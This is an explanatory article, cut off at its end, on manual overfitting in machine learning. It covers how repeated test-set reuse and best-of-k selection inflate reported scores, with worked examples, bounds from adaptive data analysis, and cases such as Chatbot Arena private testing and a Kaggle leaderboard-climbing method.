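# Manual overfitting: how repeated human choice among models on the same data inflates their apparent performance

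## Test sets, and how a person's choices can overfit to them

Manual overfitting happens when a person's repeated choices, rather than an automated search, fit a model to the chance features of a data set. It arises mostly in machine learning, where models learn from examples to make predictions, such as whether a message is spam. A researcher trains a model, measures how often it is right on a set of examples, changes something in the design, and measures again on the same examples. After enough rounds, the best score will usually be higher than the model can achieve on new data. Statisticians were warning about this by the mid-twentieth century. The evidence on how much damage it does in practice is mixed.

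### Fitting, overfitting and held-out data

A model contains parameters, which are numbers that determine what it predicts. A straight line y = mx + b has two, the slope m and the intercept b, and a large neural network has billions. Fitting a model, or training it, means setting its parameters so that its predictions match the known answers for a collection of examples, called the training set.

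A model can match its training set closely and still predict new data poorly, because any sample contains some patterns that hold in general and others that are there by luck, and a flexible model will fit both. The textbook chapter *7.4 Overfitting* (artint.info) defines overfitting as prediction from regularities that appear in the training examples but not in the world they came from. *A subtle way to over-fit*, by the mathematician John D. Cook, gives an example with 100 measurements from a cubic polynomial plus random noise. A polynomial of degree 99 can pass through all 100 points, but the curve mostly follows the noise. A polynomial of degree 49 fitted to 50 of the points matches them exactly but does a terrible job when checked against the other 50, while a cubic should do well on both halves.

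Training performance is therefore a poor guide for choosing between models. *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, explains that a model never does worse on the training data than a simpler model it includes as a special case, even if the data are pure noise. So researchers keep some data, called a holdout, out of the fitting. A holdout they use to compare candidate models during development is a validation set, and one they reserve for measuring the final model is a test set.

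The Edinburgh notes use a validation set to compare polynomials of different degrees. The fifth-degree curve had the lowest validation error and would normally be chosen, but the fourth- through seventh-degree curves all had about the same error. Different validation points could easily have favored another of the four. This does little harm as long as the researcher then measures the chosen model's error on a test set that wasn't used to choose it.

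### What a test score measures

A model's true accuracy, p, is the share of correct predictions it would make on unlimited new data from the same source. Researchers cannot observe p directly, so they estimate it with a score, which is the share of n test items that the model gets right.

Suppose the researcher settles on the model first and only then collects the test items at random. Each item is now like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "correct" with probability p. The average of n such tosses has expected value p, which makes the score an unbiased estimate: it may land too high or too low, but it does not lean either way. The typical size of the miss follows from the same picture. One toss has variance p(1 − p), the average of n independent tosses has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the square root of that is the standard error:

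standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For a model with a true accuracy of 80% and a test set of 400 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or two percentage points. Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many items. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) reports a 95% confidence interval of at most one point either side for a test set of 10,000 photographs. This agrees with the formula, since a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side.

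All of this assumes that the researcher chose the model before using the test set. If the test items helped determine the choice, the chance that the model gets a given test item right is no longer p. In an extreme case, a program that stores every test item with its answer, and guesses at random on anything else, will score 100% on the test set and do no better than chance elsewhere. Weaker forms of dependence bias the score in the same direction. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht explain in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) that once people build models with knowledge of earlier test results, those models are no longer independent of the test data, so the usual statistical guarantee doesn't apply. They add that popular test sets are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations.

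### Four rounds with one test set

Imagine a researcher training a neural network to tell diseased leaves from healthy ones. She has 2,000 training photographs and 400 test photographs, all from the same orchards, and no validation set. She never trains on the test photographs, but she looks at the test score after each change before deciding what to do next.

| Round | Change | Correct out of 400 | Test score | Decision |
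| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First version | 316 | 79.0% | Starting point |
| 2 | Crop the photographs closer to the leaf | 322 | 80.5% | Keep |
| 3 | Switch to a larger network | 318 | 79.5% | Undo |
| 4 | Add rotated copies of the training photographs | 328 | 82.0% | Keep, and report |

Suppose also, though she can't know it, that none of the changes made any difference, so all four versions have a true accuracy of exactly 80%. Every score in the table is within one standard error of that figure, and the scores vary because of which 400 leaves ended up in the test set. Her paper will still report 82.0%, and it will probably include a plausible explanation of why cropping and rotation help. Inflation is the amount by which a reported score exceeds true accuracy because of how someone chose the model. Here it is two points. In real projects, some of the changes would be true improvements,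 and the final score would combine a real gain with an accidental one. She could not separate the two using the four scores alone.

The model in her paper depends on the test photographs as well as the training photographs, even though the training program never touched the test set. If the larger network in round 3 had got five more test photographs right, she would have kept it, and round 4 would have tried the rotated copies on a different network. An ordinary learning algorithm produces a model from a training set. The procedure that produced her model used both sets, because it included the researcher, who read each test score, compared it with the last one and changed the design accordingly.

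In each round she got one look at the test set, meaning that she learned one score computed on it. Theoretical papers call this a query. Her choices were also adaptive, because she picked each new version based on earlier results on the same data. The University of Edinburgh notes describe a similar process in someone who follows good practice until the final test score disappoints. The person then thinks of something they should have done differently, and one change leads to another. No single re-run seems harmful, "but the effects build up."

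Cook treats all the candidate models as one larger model in the shape of a tree. A single setting at the top selects which candidate to use, and below it are each candidate's ordinary parameters. Someone who trains every candidate on the training set and then picks the one with the best test score has fitted those parameters to the training data and the top setting to the test data.

Cook illustrates this with a straight line. Suppose the rules allow a researcher to fit only one parameter, and to use the test data only for "model selection". She fixes the intercept b, fits the slope m to the training data, and checks the result on the test set, then repeats this with other values of b until she finds the best one. Although she has formally selected among many one-parameter models, she has in effect fitted a two-parameter line, using the test data to choose b. Cook does not think this matters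 much with two candidates, but he is concerned about software that tries millions. A person working by hand tries some number in between, usually without keeping count.

One of Cook's readers replied that a third set of data solves the problem, and that anyone who changes the model after seeing the test result has in effect turned the test set into a validation set. By that reasoning, the leaf researcher has a validation set of 400 photographs and no test set after round 4.

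### How researchers came to describe the problem

Andrew Ng, in *Preventing “Overfitting” of Cross-Validation data*, attributed the warning about choosing from a large set of candidates on noisy validation data to "folklore", and cited work by the statistician John Tukey from 1949 and 1953. Richard Duda and Peter Hart included the warning in their 1973 textbook on pattern recognition, in a passage that Hardt and Recht quote. Early researchers, who had very few samples, often made the mistake of "testing on the training data". Duda and Hart also described a less obvious mistake, "training on the testing data", in which someone refines a classifier many times, basing each change on another test on the same data. They remarked that this often goes unnoticed until new test samples arrive.

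In 2005 the machine learning researcher John Langford published a list of eleven such practices, *Clever Methods of Overfitting*, on his blog. He used "overfitting" broadly, for any way of overstating how well a system performs. Two of his entries describe the leaf researcher. In "parameter tweak overfitting", someone chooses a learning algorithm's many adjustable settings by test set performance, for example by picking the input features that give the best test score. In "human-loop overfitting", which Langford called subtle, a person acts as part of the learning algorithm and nobody accounts for the overfitting done by person and computer together. In his example, a researcher uses no test scores but runs a program to group similar items in the combined training and test examples, and lets the groups guide the choice of algorithm. His remedy was to deny the person access to the test examples.

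Other entries extend the idea from one person to a whole field. Under "old datasets", Langford described how researchers design algorithms to do well on data that has been public for years, each learning from earlier results. He thought keeping the test examples private would slow this process but not end it. Under "overfitting by review", ten people submit papers to a conference, which accepts the one with the best result. Some entries concern errors that can occur without repeated testing, such as faulty confidence intervals. Langford wrote that he had seen every method on the list in use, and admitted to using two himself, and possibly a third. When the site KDnuggets reprinted the list in 2015 as *11 Clever Methods of Overfitting and how to avoid them*, its editor also admitted to using several.

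The practice is also jokingly called "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the standard algorithm for training neural networks. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the parameters by a small step in whichever direction reduces the error. In the joke, a student takes the place of the algorithm, and design choices take the place of the parameters. Wiktionary's *graduate student descent* credits the phrase to the computer scientist David McAllester and gives a first written use from April 2011.

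*HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues, 2019) describes how a student repeatedly adjusts a model using the same limited data. The student starts from a baseline or the best published model, measures its performance and tries modifications without a firm hypothesis. When one brings a small gain, the student tries more changes in that direction until no nearby change does better. By then the result is often publishable, and the student devises an explanation for it. In the authors' experience, a final check on untouched data is often missing. They write as insiders and did not count how often this happens.

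### Contamination and distribution shift

A model can score well on its test set and badly afterwards for reasons other than manual overfitting. The blog post *train test split* (2025) describes three kinds of overfitting distinguished by Recht. Statistical overfitting is the chance error of a finite test set, which the standard error measures. Adaptive overfitting comes from looking at the test set too much, and it shows up as a worse score on a new sample from the same source. Contextual overfitting occurs when the new data differ in some way from the training data, which most of the literature calls distribution shift. Manual overfitting is adaptive overfitting in which a person, rather than a search program, makes the choices.

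Recht and colleagues had already written a similar division as a sum. Their version uses error rates, but it works equally well with accuracies. Let S be the old test set, D the source it came from, S′ a new test set and D′ the source of the new one. Then

score on S − score on S′ = (score on S − accuracy on D) + (accuracy on D − accuracy on D′) + (accuracy on D′ − score on S′)

They call the first bracket the adaptivity gap, the second the distribution gap and the third the generalization gap. The third comes only from chance, because nobody used S′ to choose the model. The first includes some chance error as well as any inflation.

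Suppose the leaf researcher tests her 82% model on 400 new photographs from a region with different trees. Its true accuracy there is 74%, but it scores 75% on the new test set. The seven-point drop is the sum of a two-point adaptivity gap and a six-point distribution gap, minus one point of luck on the new test set. She cannot separate these, because she sees only the 82% and the 75%.

Researchers have misread such drops in published work. Gencoglu and colleagues expected that most researchers in effect use the test set as a validation set, and they cited as proof a 4 to 15% fall in accuracy on a new test set for CIFAR-10, a popular collection of small images. But Recht's group, which built the new test set, had written in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) that their results did not support adaptive overfitting as the cause, and pointed to distribution shift instead.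 They based this on tests of many models, old and new. If years of tuning on one test set had caused the fall, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost the least.

There is some disagreement about what counts as overfitting. *train test split* describes a small simulation in which the best of 24 models scored an average of 1.5 points above its true accuracy, and classifies this as a mixture of statistical and adaptive overfitting. It says Recht would probably reject the label because the ranking of the models would stay the same. Inflation that preserves the ranking may not matter to a researcher choosing a model, but it matters a good deal to someone who needs to know how many diseased leaves the model will miss.

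Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, falls outside Recht's three kinds. It has become a common worry with language models because their developers train them on huge collections of web pages. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, explains that evaluators then do not know what a model saw in training, and a worse model "may have simply crammed better for the test." In the sum above, contamination would raise the first bracket, as manual overfitting does, but through the training data rather than through a person's repeated choices. Even a researcher who looks at the test score only once can therefore report a contaminated result. The leaf researcher overfitted to her 400 photographs although none of them was in the training set, so a search for duplicates between the two sets would have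 found none.

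## Why the best score among several models is too high

The leaf researcher decided on each version after seeing how the previous one had scored. The arithmetic is easier when the choice of models doesn't depend on earlier scores. Suppose a researcher fixes a list of k models before using the test set, scores each model once, and reports the highest score. That score will still be too high on average, and a short calculation gives the amount.

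### The best of k equally good models

Suppose all k models have the same true accuracy p and make their mistakes independently, so that knowing one model failed on an item doesn't help predict whether another will. Each score equals p plus a chance error. With a few hundred test items or more, these errors closely follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) centered on zero, with a standard deviation equal to the standard error. Because the models differ in score only by chance, picking the one with the highest score means picking the one with the largest error, which is usually positive.

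The chance that any one score lands more than z standard errors above p shrinks roughly in line with e^(−z²/2). Among k scores, about k × e^(−z²/2) will therefore land that high. This number falls to one when z² = 2 ln k, where ln is the natural logarithm, so the highest score should be somewhere near that level:

inflation ≈ standard error × √(2 ln k)

The actual average is somewhat lower, and a short proof shows it can never be higher. Let M be the largest of the k errors, measured in standard errors, and let E be the average over many test sets. For any positive number t, e^(t·E[M]) is at most E[e^(tM)], because the exponential curve bends upward. E[e^(tM)] is at most the sum of E[e^(tX)] over all k errors X, which is k × e^(t²/2) for normal errors. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (ln k)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln k), where it equals √(2 ln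 k).

With 1,000 test items and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.26 percentage points. The table compares the formula with the exact average of the largest of k normal errors.

| Models on the list | Average inflation, in points | Standard error × √(2 ln k) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 4.7 |

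The first few comparisons inflate the best score the most. Going from one model to 10 adds 1.9 points, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.9. The leaf researcher had four versions and a standard error of two points. If she had fixed those four in advance and the errors in their scores had been independent, the average inflation would have been 2.1 points, so the two points in her paper were not unusual.

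### A guarantee for a fixed list

An average does not show how misleading an unlucky test set could be. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, limits the chance of a large error for a single model chosen in advance. The probability that the model's score differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of test items.

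For k models, the probability that at least one score misses by more than ε is no greater than the sum of the k separate probabilities, which is at most 2k × e^(−2nε²). Mathematicians call this step the union bound. Setting the total equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, every score on the list is within ε of its model's true accuracy, including the top score, whichever model it belongs to. For 1,000 items and δ = 5%, ε is 4.3 percentage points for one model, 5.5 for 10, 6.4 for 100 and 9.4 for a million.

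These figures are much larger than the averages in the table because the guarantee has to hold on 95% of test sets, for any true accuracies and any pattern of shared mistakes. But they depend on k only through its logarithm, so a researcher who doubles the test set to 2,000 items can keep the 6.4-point guarantee while lengthening the list from 100 models to 400,000. The argument applies only if nobody changes the list after seeing a score.

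### What makes the inflation smaller

A larger test set reduces the standard error, and the inflation shrinks in proportion to that error. If 100 independent models each have a true accuracy of 80%, the best score among them is about 10 points too high on a test set of 100 items, 3.2 points on 1,000 and one point on 10,000.

Real models also tend to make the same mistakes. A test set that happens to contain many easy items raises all their scores together, so it doesn't affect which model scores highest. Choosing the highest score causes inflation only through luck that differs between models. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the inflation for equally good models is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if their scores were independent. A correlation of 0.75 halves the inflation, and models that give identical answers produce none, however many there are.

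In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated the statistical correction needed when a company tests 27 related language models and publishes the best. It was the same as for 5 to 19 independent models, depending on how similar the 27 were. That similarity is hard to judge from outside. In one family of models, the correlation was 0.90 when Yang and Chen pooled all the test questions, but only 0.46 for the score that would decide the ranking. That score was an equal-weight average of two benchmarks, and most of its chance variation came from the smaller one, on which the models' answers differed more.

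Inflation also shrinks when some models are clearly better than others, because luck then seldom decides the winner. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies the problem for decisions in general, such as choosing the investment with the highest estimated value. In one example, three options have true values spaced Δ apart, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The table shows how much the winner's estimate exceeds its true value on average. The figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, because a simulation error in the original paper made the inflation appear to shrink much faster as Δ grows.

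| Δ, in standard deviations | Average overestimate | Chance of picking the best option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

On the 1,000-item test set, one standard deviation is 1.26 points. Three models whose true accuracies are that far apart would inflate the best score by about 0.7 points on average, compared with 1.1 points for three equally accurate models.

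*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examined the leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The leaderboard listed 173 models, and two of them shared the lead at 79.2%. The standard error at that score is 1.8 points, so if all 173 models were equally good and their scores varied independently, the best score would be nearly five points too high on average. Xu and colleagues repeatedly redrew the tasks and ranked the models again, and estimated that the leaders' scores were only 0.9 points too high. The inflation was presumably smaller because most of the models were too weak to win by luck and the strong ones failed on many of the same tasks. Even so, the top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

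### A score that is too high and a choice that is wrong

Smith and Winkler called the overestimate the optimizer's curse. The error lies in believing the winner's estimate. The curse "is not that the optimizer is making bad decisions", as a 2026 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, also titled *The optimizer’s curse*, points out. With Δ = 1 in the table, picking the highest estimate finds the best option 73% of the time, compared with a third of the time for picking at random. If the options are all equal, picking the luckiest one does no harm. A researcher with no other information about her models, and equally precise scores for all of them, can do no better than take the top scorer, but she shouldn't promise that it will keep scoring as well.

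The choice itself can be wrong when chance raises some candidates' scores more than others'. This can happen when the test sets differ in size. A score on 100 items has about three times the standard error of a score on 1,000, so a model tested on 100 is more likely to come first by chance. It can also happen when teams try different numbers of models. Suppose one team submits a single model with a true accuracy of 82%, and a rival team tests 100 independent models, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and submits the best scorer. On 1,000 items, the rival's score will average 83.2%. The rival team lost nothing by choosing its top scorer, since its models were equally accurate, but a customer who compares the two published scores will probably buy the worse model.

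Leaderboard scores often don't justify the exact order of the models, even before accounting for private attempts. When Xu and colleagues resampled the SWE-bench Verified ranking, the top two models each came first only about 30% of the time, and the third-placed model 26%. Yang and Chen checked 394 pairs of adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher model's lead was too small to count as statistical evidence that it was better.

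### Freedman's experiment with pure noise

Selection can also produce a strong result from data that contain no pattern. The statistician David Freedman showed this in 1983 with a simulation he ran 10 times. Alexej (2017) ran it 1,000 times in *Freedman's paradox*.

Each simulated data set has 100 rows, with 50 columns of random numbers as predictors and one more as the outcome. None of the predictors is related to the outcome. The analyst first fits a linear regression, which predicts the outcome from a weighted sum of all 50 predictors. Each predictor gets a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce an association at least as strong as the one observed. The analyst then drops every predictor with a p-value of 0.25 or more and fits a second regression to the same 100 rows.

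In Alexej's runs, the p-value for the whole regression averaged 0.50 at the first step, as it should for noise, and 0.01 at the second, well below the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The F statistic, which measures how much the predictors explain relative to what they leave unexplained and is close to 1 for noise, rose from 1.05 to 3.28. The share of the variation in the outcome that the predictors explained fell from 50% to 31% because there were fewer of them, but 31% was still far more than so few useless predictors would normally explain.

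About a quarter of the 50 predictors, 12 or 13, will pass the first step by luck. The second test assumes that the analyst chose them before seeing any data. This is the best-of-k problem with a group of winners instead of one, and one round of selection is enough to cause it. The effect is so strong here because there are 50 predictors for only 100 rows.

### Cawley and Talbot's tuning experiments

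Many learning algorithms have hyperparameters, which are settings that someone must choose before fitting begins, such as how strongly to penalize complicated models. Researchers usually choose them by cross-validation. They divide the data into several parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat until each part has served as the test. The average of these scores is less noisy than a score from one small validation set, but it is still an estimate from limited data. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) measured how far a search can overfit to this average. They began with artificial data, for which they could compute the true error.

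They generated 1,000 data sets of 64 examples each and let a program adjust the settings step by step to reduce the cross-validation error. That error kept falling for all 100 steps, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 and then slowly rose. The later steps therefore chose worse settings and also made the error estimate more optimistic. In a related experiment, they chose settings using validation sets of either 64 or 256 examples. The larger sets led to settings much closer to the best possible ones and to fewer bad models.

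They then compared two versions of one algorithm on 13 standard benchmark data sets. The simple version had one setting for all input features, while the flexible version had a separate setting for each. The flexible version is identical to the simple one when all its settings are equal, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. In practice, it had a significantly higher error rate on most of the data sets. On a heart disease data set, its error rate was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple version, even though it had scored better on the criterion used for tuning.

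Cawley and Talbot's last experiment examined a habit close to manual overfitting. A researcher tunes the settings once on all the data, often by hand in what they call a "preliminary study", and then uses cross-validation to measure performance with those settings, which the test portions have already influenced. Cawley and Talbot compared this with a stricter procedure that repeats the tuning from scratch in each round, using only that round's training portion. The habit made error rates look lower on all 13 data sets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 points, although there were only two settings to tune. The largest difference, 1.19 points, was on breast cancer data. Three competing algorithms had finished within about 0.2 points of one another on the same data under a strict procedure, so a researcher could easily mistake a drop that large for a better algorithm.

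The inflation also differed between algorithms. Another common shortcut tunes on five versions of the data and reuses the median settings everywhere. On the heart data, one algorithm gained 1.01 points from this and another 0.27. Cawley and Talbot found that the shortcut raised scores most where the tuning method was least reliable. A comparison can therefore be unfair even when every algorithm goes through the same flawed procedure.

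### Overtuning, where a program counts the trials

Unlike a person working by hand, a search program can log every combination of settings and its score. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalyzed logs from seven large published studies. This analysis used only searches that drew settings at random or from a fixed grid. Earlier scores did not affect what the program tried next, so these searches fit the case of a list fixed in advance.

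Schneider and colleagues use "meta-overfitting" for the gap between the winner's validation error and its true error, which corresponds to inflation. They use "overtuning" for a loss in true performance. During a search, the program replaces its current best settings whenever a new trial scores better. Overtuning is the amount by which the final winner's true error exceeds the lowest true error among all the settings that led at some point. For example, if the successive leaders have true errors of 12%, 10% and 11%, the overtuning is one percentage point. Inflation can occur without overtuning, as when each new leader has a lower true error than the last, but that error is still higher than its validation error.

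The analysis excluded the 38.5% of searches that had hardly improved true performance at any point. Of the rest, about 60% had no overtuning at all, and in another 10% or so it erased less than a tenth of the improvement the search had found. In about 10%, it erased the entire improvement or more, so the final settings were no better than the first ones tried. One study had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half the searches had some.

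Schneider and colleagues used one of the seven studies, which had systematically varied the conditions with 500 trials per search, to estimate what affected overtuning. Overtuning was less common and less severe with 5,000 examples than with 500, and with repeated cross-validation than with a single validation set. Longer searches made it more likely, but the effect leveled off, much as √(2 ln k) does. For the simplest algorithm, tuned for accuracy on 500 examples with a single validation set, they estimated an average gap of about three points between validation score and true performance. Using 5,000 examples removed most of that gap.

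Tuning a language model has a similar effect. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the winner's score was consistently too high in tests with 11 open-weight models.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

In 2025 a dispute broke out over whether companies were doing the same thing on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard of language models. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings like those in chess, where a lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of the time. Companies could enter unreleased models under code names and see how they did before deciding which to release.

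In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to count these private entries. From January to March 2025, they collected 5,864 contests from the site, asking the anonymous models who had built them. They traced 27 private models to Meta, all in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 to Google. They found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images, bringing Meta's total to 43. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

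The paper proves that the best of several noisy ratings is higher on average than a single one, as in the calculation above. It also simulates a company whose variants have an average rating of 1,200. Testing 20 of them and keeping the best raised the expected rating by about 50 points, though a summary elsewhere in the paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants. In a small trial on the real site, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one Cohere model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097.

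Two copies of a model that give the same answers get the same score on an ordinary test set. On Chatbot Arena, each entry gets its own questions, opponents and voters, so copies can score differently by chance, and a company could raise its best score by submitting the same model repeatedly.

The site's operators rejected much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They objected that the size of the simulated gain depended on the assumed spread of the variants' ratings, not on data from the site. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. They also noted that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, that their testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any company could use it if there was capacity.

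The 11-point figure is plausible for variants that differ only by luck. With 3,000 votes in evenly matched contests, a rating has a standard error of about six points, so the best of 50 equal entries would be rated about 14 points too high. The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* also includes variants that differ in real quality. Some of its 50 points would therefore come from finding a better model, which is an advantage over companies with fewer tries but is not inflation. LMArena argued that helping companies find their best model is good. However, the overlapping margins of error do not settle the matter in its favor, because a company that publishes the higher of two ratings benefits from chance differences within those margins.

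LMArena's better argument is that voting continues after release. The new votes played no part in the selection, so they dilute the early luck. If a model is selected on 3,000 votes and then collects 3,000 more, the inflation in its combined rating falls by about half. An ordinary test set gets no new data like this. For companies that had tested more than 10 models in parallel, LMArena promised to label a rating "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

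Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every private result permanently and to cap the number of variants, for example at three at a time. The site's operators first replied by stressing that they published scores only for publicly released models. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) complained that this reply did not address companies picking their best result. He wanted the operators to disclose how many variants were behind each top rating and how the others had scored. Singh and colleagues had no access to those scores, so they could not measure how much Meta or Google gained.

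## What changes when each model is chosen after seeing earlier scores

The guarantee for a fixed list of models no longer applies once a researcher uses some of the scores to decide what to test next. Each score gives a little information about the correct answers to the test items, and a later model chosen using that information can score higher on those items without being any better on new data.

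In a hypothetical competition with 4,000 yes-or-no questions, the organizer keeps the correct answers, called labels, secret and tells each contestant what share she got right. One contestant submits a list of guesses, changes her answer to the first question and submits the list again. Her score rises by 1/4,000 if the new answer is correct and falls by the same amount if the old one was. After doing this for every question, she knows all the labels and can score 100%, but she would still have to guess on a new question.

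This takes thousands of submissions, but a contestant can gain a lot from far fewer. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, asked how many adaptive choices a data set can support. Leaving out constant factors, there are two cases:

- If the researcher fixes k models in advance, the largest error among their scores on n items is at most about √(log k / n).
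- If she can choose each model after seeing earlier scores, the largest error can reach about √(k / n).

To go from 100 models to 10,000 with the same accuracy, a researcher may need 100 times as many test items if she chooses each model after seeing earlier scores, but at most twice as many if she fixes all the models in advance. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, point out that the worst-case error from reusing the test set, √(k / n), is also the error she would get by splitting the n items into k pieces and using a fresh piece for each of k models.

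### A majority vote among random guesses

In 2015 Moritz Hardt demonstrated the higher rate with a very simple method. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, analyze it for competitions like those on the website Kaggle, which splits its hidden labels into two parts. Contestants see scores from one part during the competition, and the other part decides the final ranking. The method has three steps:

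1. Submit k lists of random yes-or-no answers without looking at the questions.
2. Keep the lists that score above 50%.
3. For each question, give the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

Suppose the public score uses 4,000 labels and the contestant submits 400 random lists. Each list has a true accuracy of 50%, and its score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 4,000), or 0.79 percentage points. The largest of 400 independent normal errors averages 2.97 standard errors, so the best single list will score about 52.3% because of the same best-of-k inflation as before.

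The vote does better, scoring about 57%. About 200 of the lists will score above 50%. A positive normal error averages √(2/π), or 0.80, standard errors, so the kept lists average 50.63%. Each therefore answers any given public question correctly with a probability of about 0.5063. Out of 200 votes on a question, the expected number of correct ones is 101.26, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25), or 7.07. The majority is right if more than 100 votes are correct. That threshold is 1.26 votes, or 0.18 standard deviations, below the expected number, and a normal variable exceeds it 57.1% of the time.

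The final list's true accuracy is still 50%. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, each list also contained answers to 8,000 questions that did not count toward the public score. The public scores did not depend on the correct answers to those questions, so the final list's answers to them were random and about half were right.

With k lists and n labels, the vote inflates the score by roughly 0.23 × √(k / n). The table shows expected scores on 4,000 labels.

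| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 57.1% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 71.4% |

The best single list benefits from only one lucky draw, while the vote combines many small advantages on the same 4,000 labels. The sum of these advantages grows in proportion to the number of lists, but the random variation in the votes grows only with the square root of that number.

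A list that scores 49% is as useful to a contestant as one that scores 51%, because she can reverse all its answers. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt use every list and give more weight to those with scores further from chance in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019). For 400 lists and 4,000 labels, this raises the expected score to about 62%. Blum and Hardt showed that rounding the scores stops the simple vote from working only if the rounding error is larger than about 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. Here that is 1.6 points.

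### Counting models that nobody submitted

The contestant could have written down all 400 random lists before the competition opened, so the guarantee for a fixed list covers them. With 95% probability, all 400 scores are within 3.5 points of 50%. Only the 401st submission depended on earlier scores, and its score is seven points too high. Dwork and colleagues note that one round of adaptivity is enough to cause this error, and they cite Freedman's experiment with pure noise as a simpler example.

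Lengthening the list from 400 models to 401 barely changes the guarantee, so the number of submissions can't explain the failure. The union bound covers only a list fixed before anyone sees a score, and the contestant did not know in advance which vote she would submit. To be certain of including it, the list would need a vote for every subset of the 400 random submissions, or 2^400 votes in all. Some of these match the hidden labels well by luck, and she could use the scores to find one. For a list of 2^400 votes, the guarantee is 18.7 points, which covers the result.

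*Patterns, predictions, and actions* represents the general case as a tree. The researcher's first model is at the root. Its score on n items can take n + 1 values, and each value may lead her to a different second model. After k rounds, the tree contains up to about (n + 1)^k models. The tree depends on how she would respond to each possible score but not on the labels, so the union bound applies to all the models in it. The worst-case error depends on the logarithm of the number of models, which is about k × ln(n + 1) for the tree, compared with ln k for a fixed list of k models. For 400 full scores on 4,000 labels, the bound on the error is 64 points, which is too large to be useful.

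The tree can be much smaller if the researcher ignores most of the information in each score. The leaf researcher reacted only to whether each new version beat the best one so far. She would have tried the same second version whatever the first one scored, and each later result could lead her to one of two next versions. Her four rounds therefore involved eight possible models (1 + 1 + 2 + 4). With 400 test photographs, this weakens the guarantee only from 8.0 points, for a fixed list of four, to 8.5. If she continued to 100 versions, the guarantee would be 30 points, compared with 10 for a fixed list of 100.

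Methods that return something other than plain scores can support more looks at the same data. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) lists a method with an error of about √(r log k / n) when earlier answers influence later choices in only r rounds. Without that limit on rounds, adding random noise to the answers allows about n² looks. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that no method without randomness can guarantee accurate answers for much more than n looks. Their proof assumes an opponent who has unlimited computing power and knows exactly how the method works.

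### The Heritage Health Prize

Hardt also estimated how much the vote could have helped a competitor in the Heritage Health Prize, which ran on Kaggle for two years with a prize pool of $3 million. The labels were positive numbers, so he adapted the method. He made random mixtures of two sets of predictions, taking each case's prediction from one set or the other, and kept the mixtures with a lower error than the average of the two sets. For each case, he then used the prediction that appeared in most of the kept mixtures.

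In his reconstruction, this reduced the public leaderboard error from 0.462 to 0.452, enough to climb from rank 146 to rank 6 within about 700 submissions. One team in the real competition made 671 submissions.

Hardt did not have the correct answers, so he simulated plausible ones from information that Kaggle had released, and he warned readers not to treat his figures as definitive. The simulation shows that the method can work with numerical labels and a realistic number of submissions, but the exact rank it reaches depends on his assumptions. The higher rank would not have won any money, because the final ranking used separate labels.

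### How much a choice reveals about the scores

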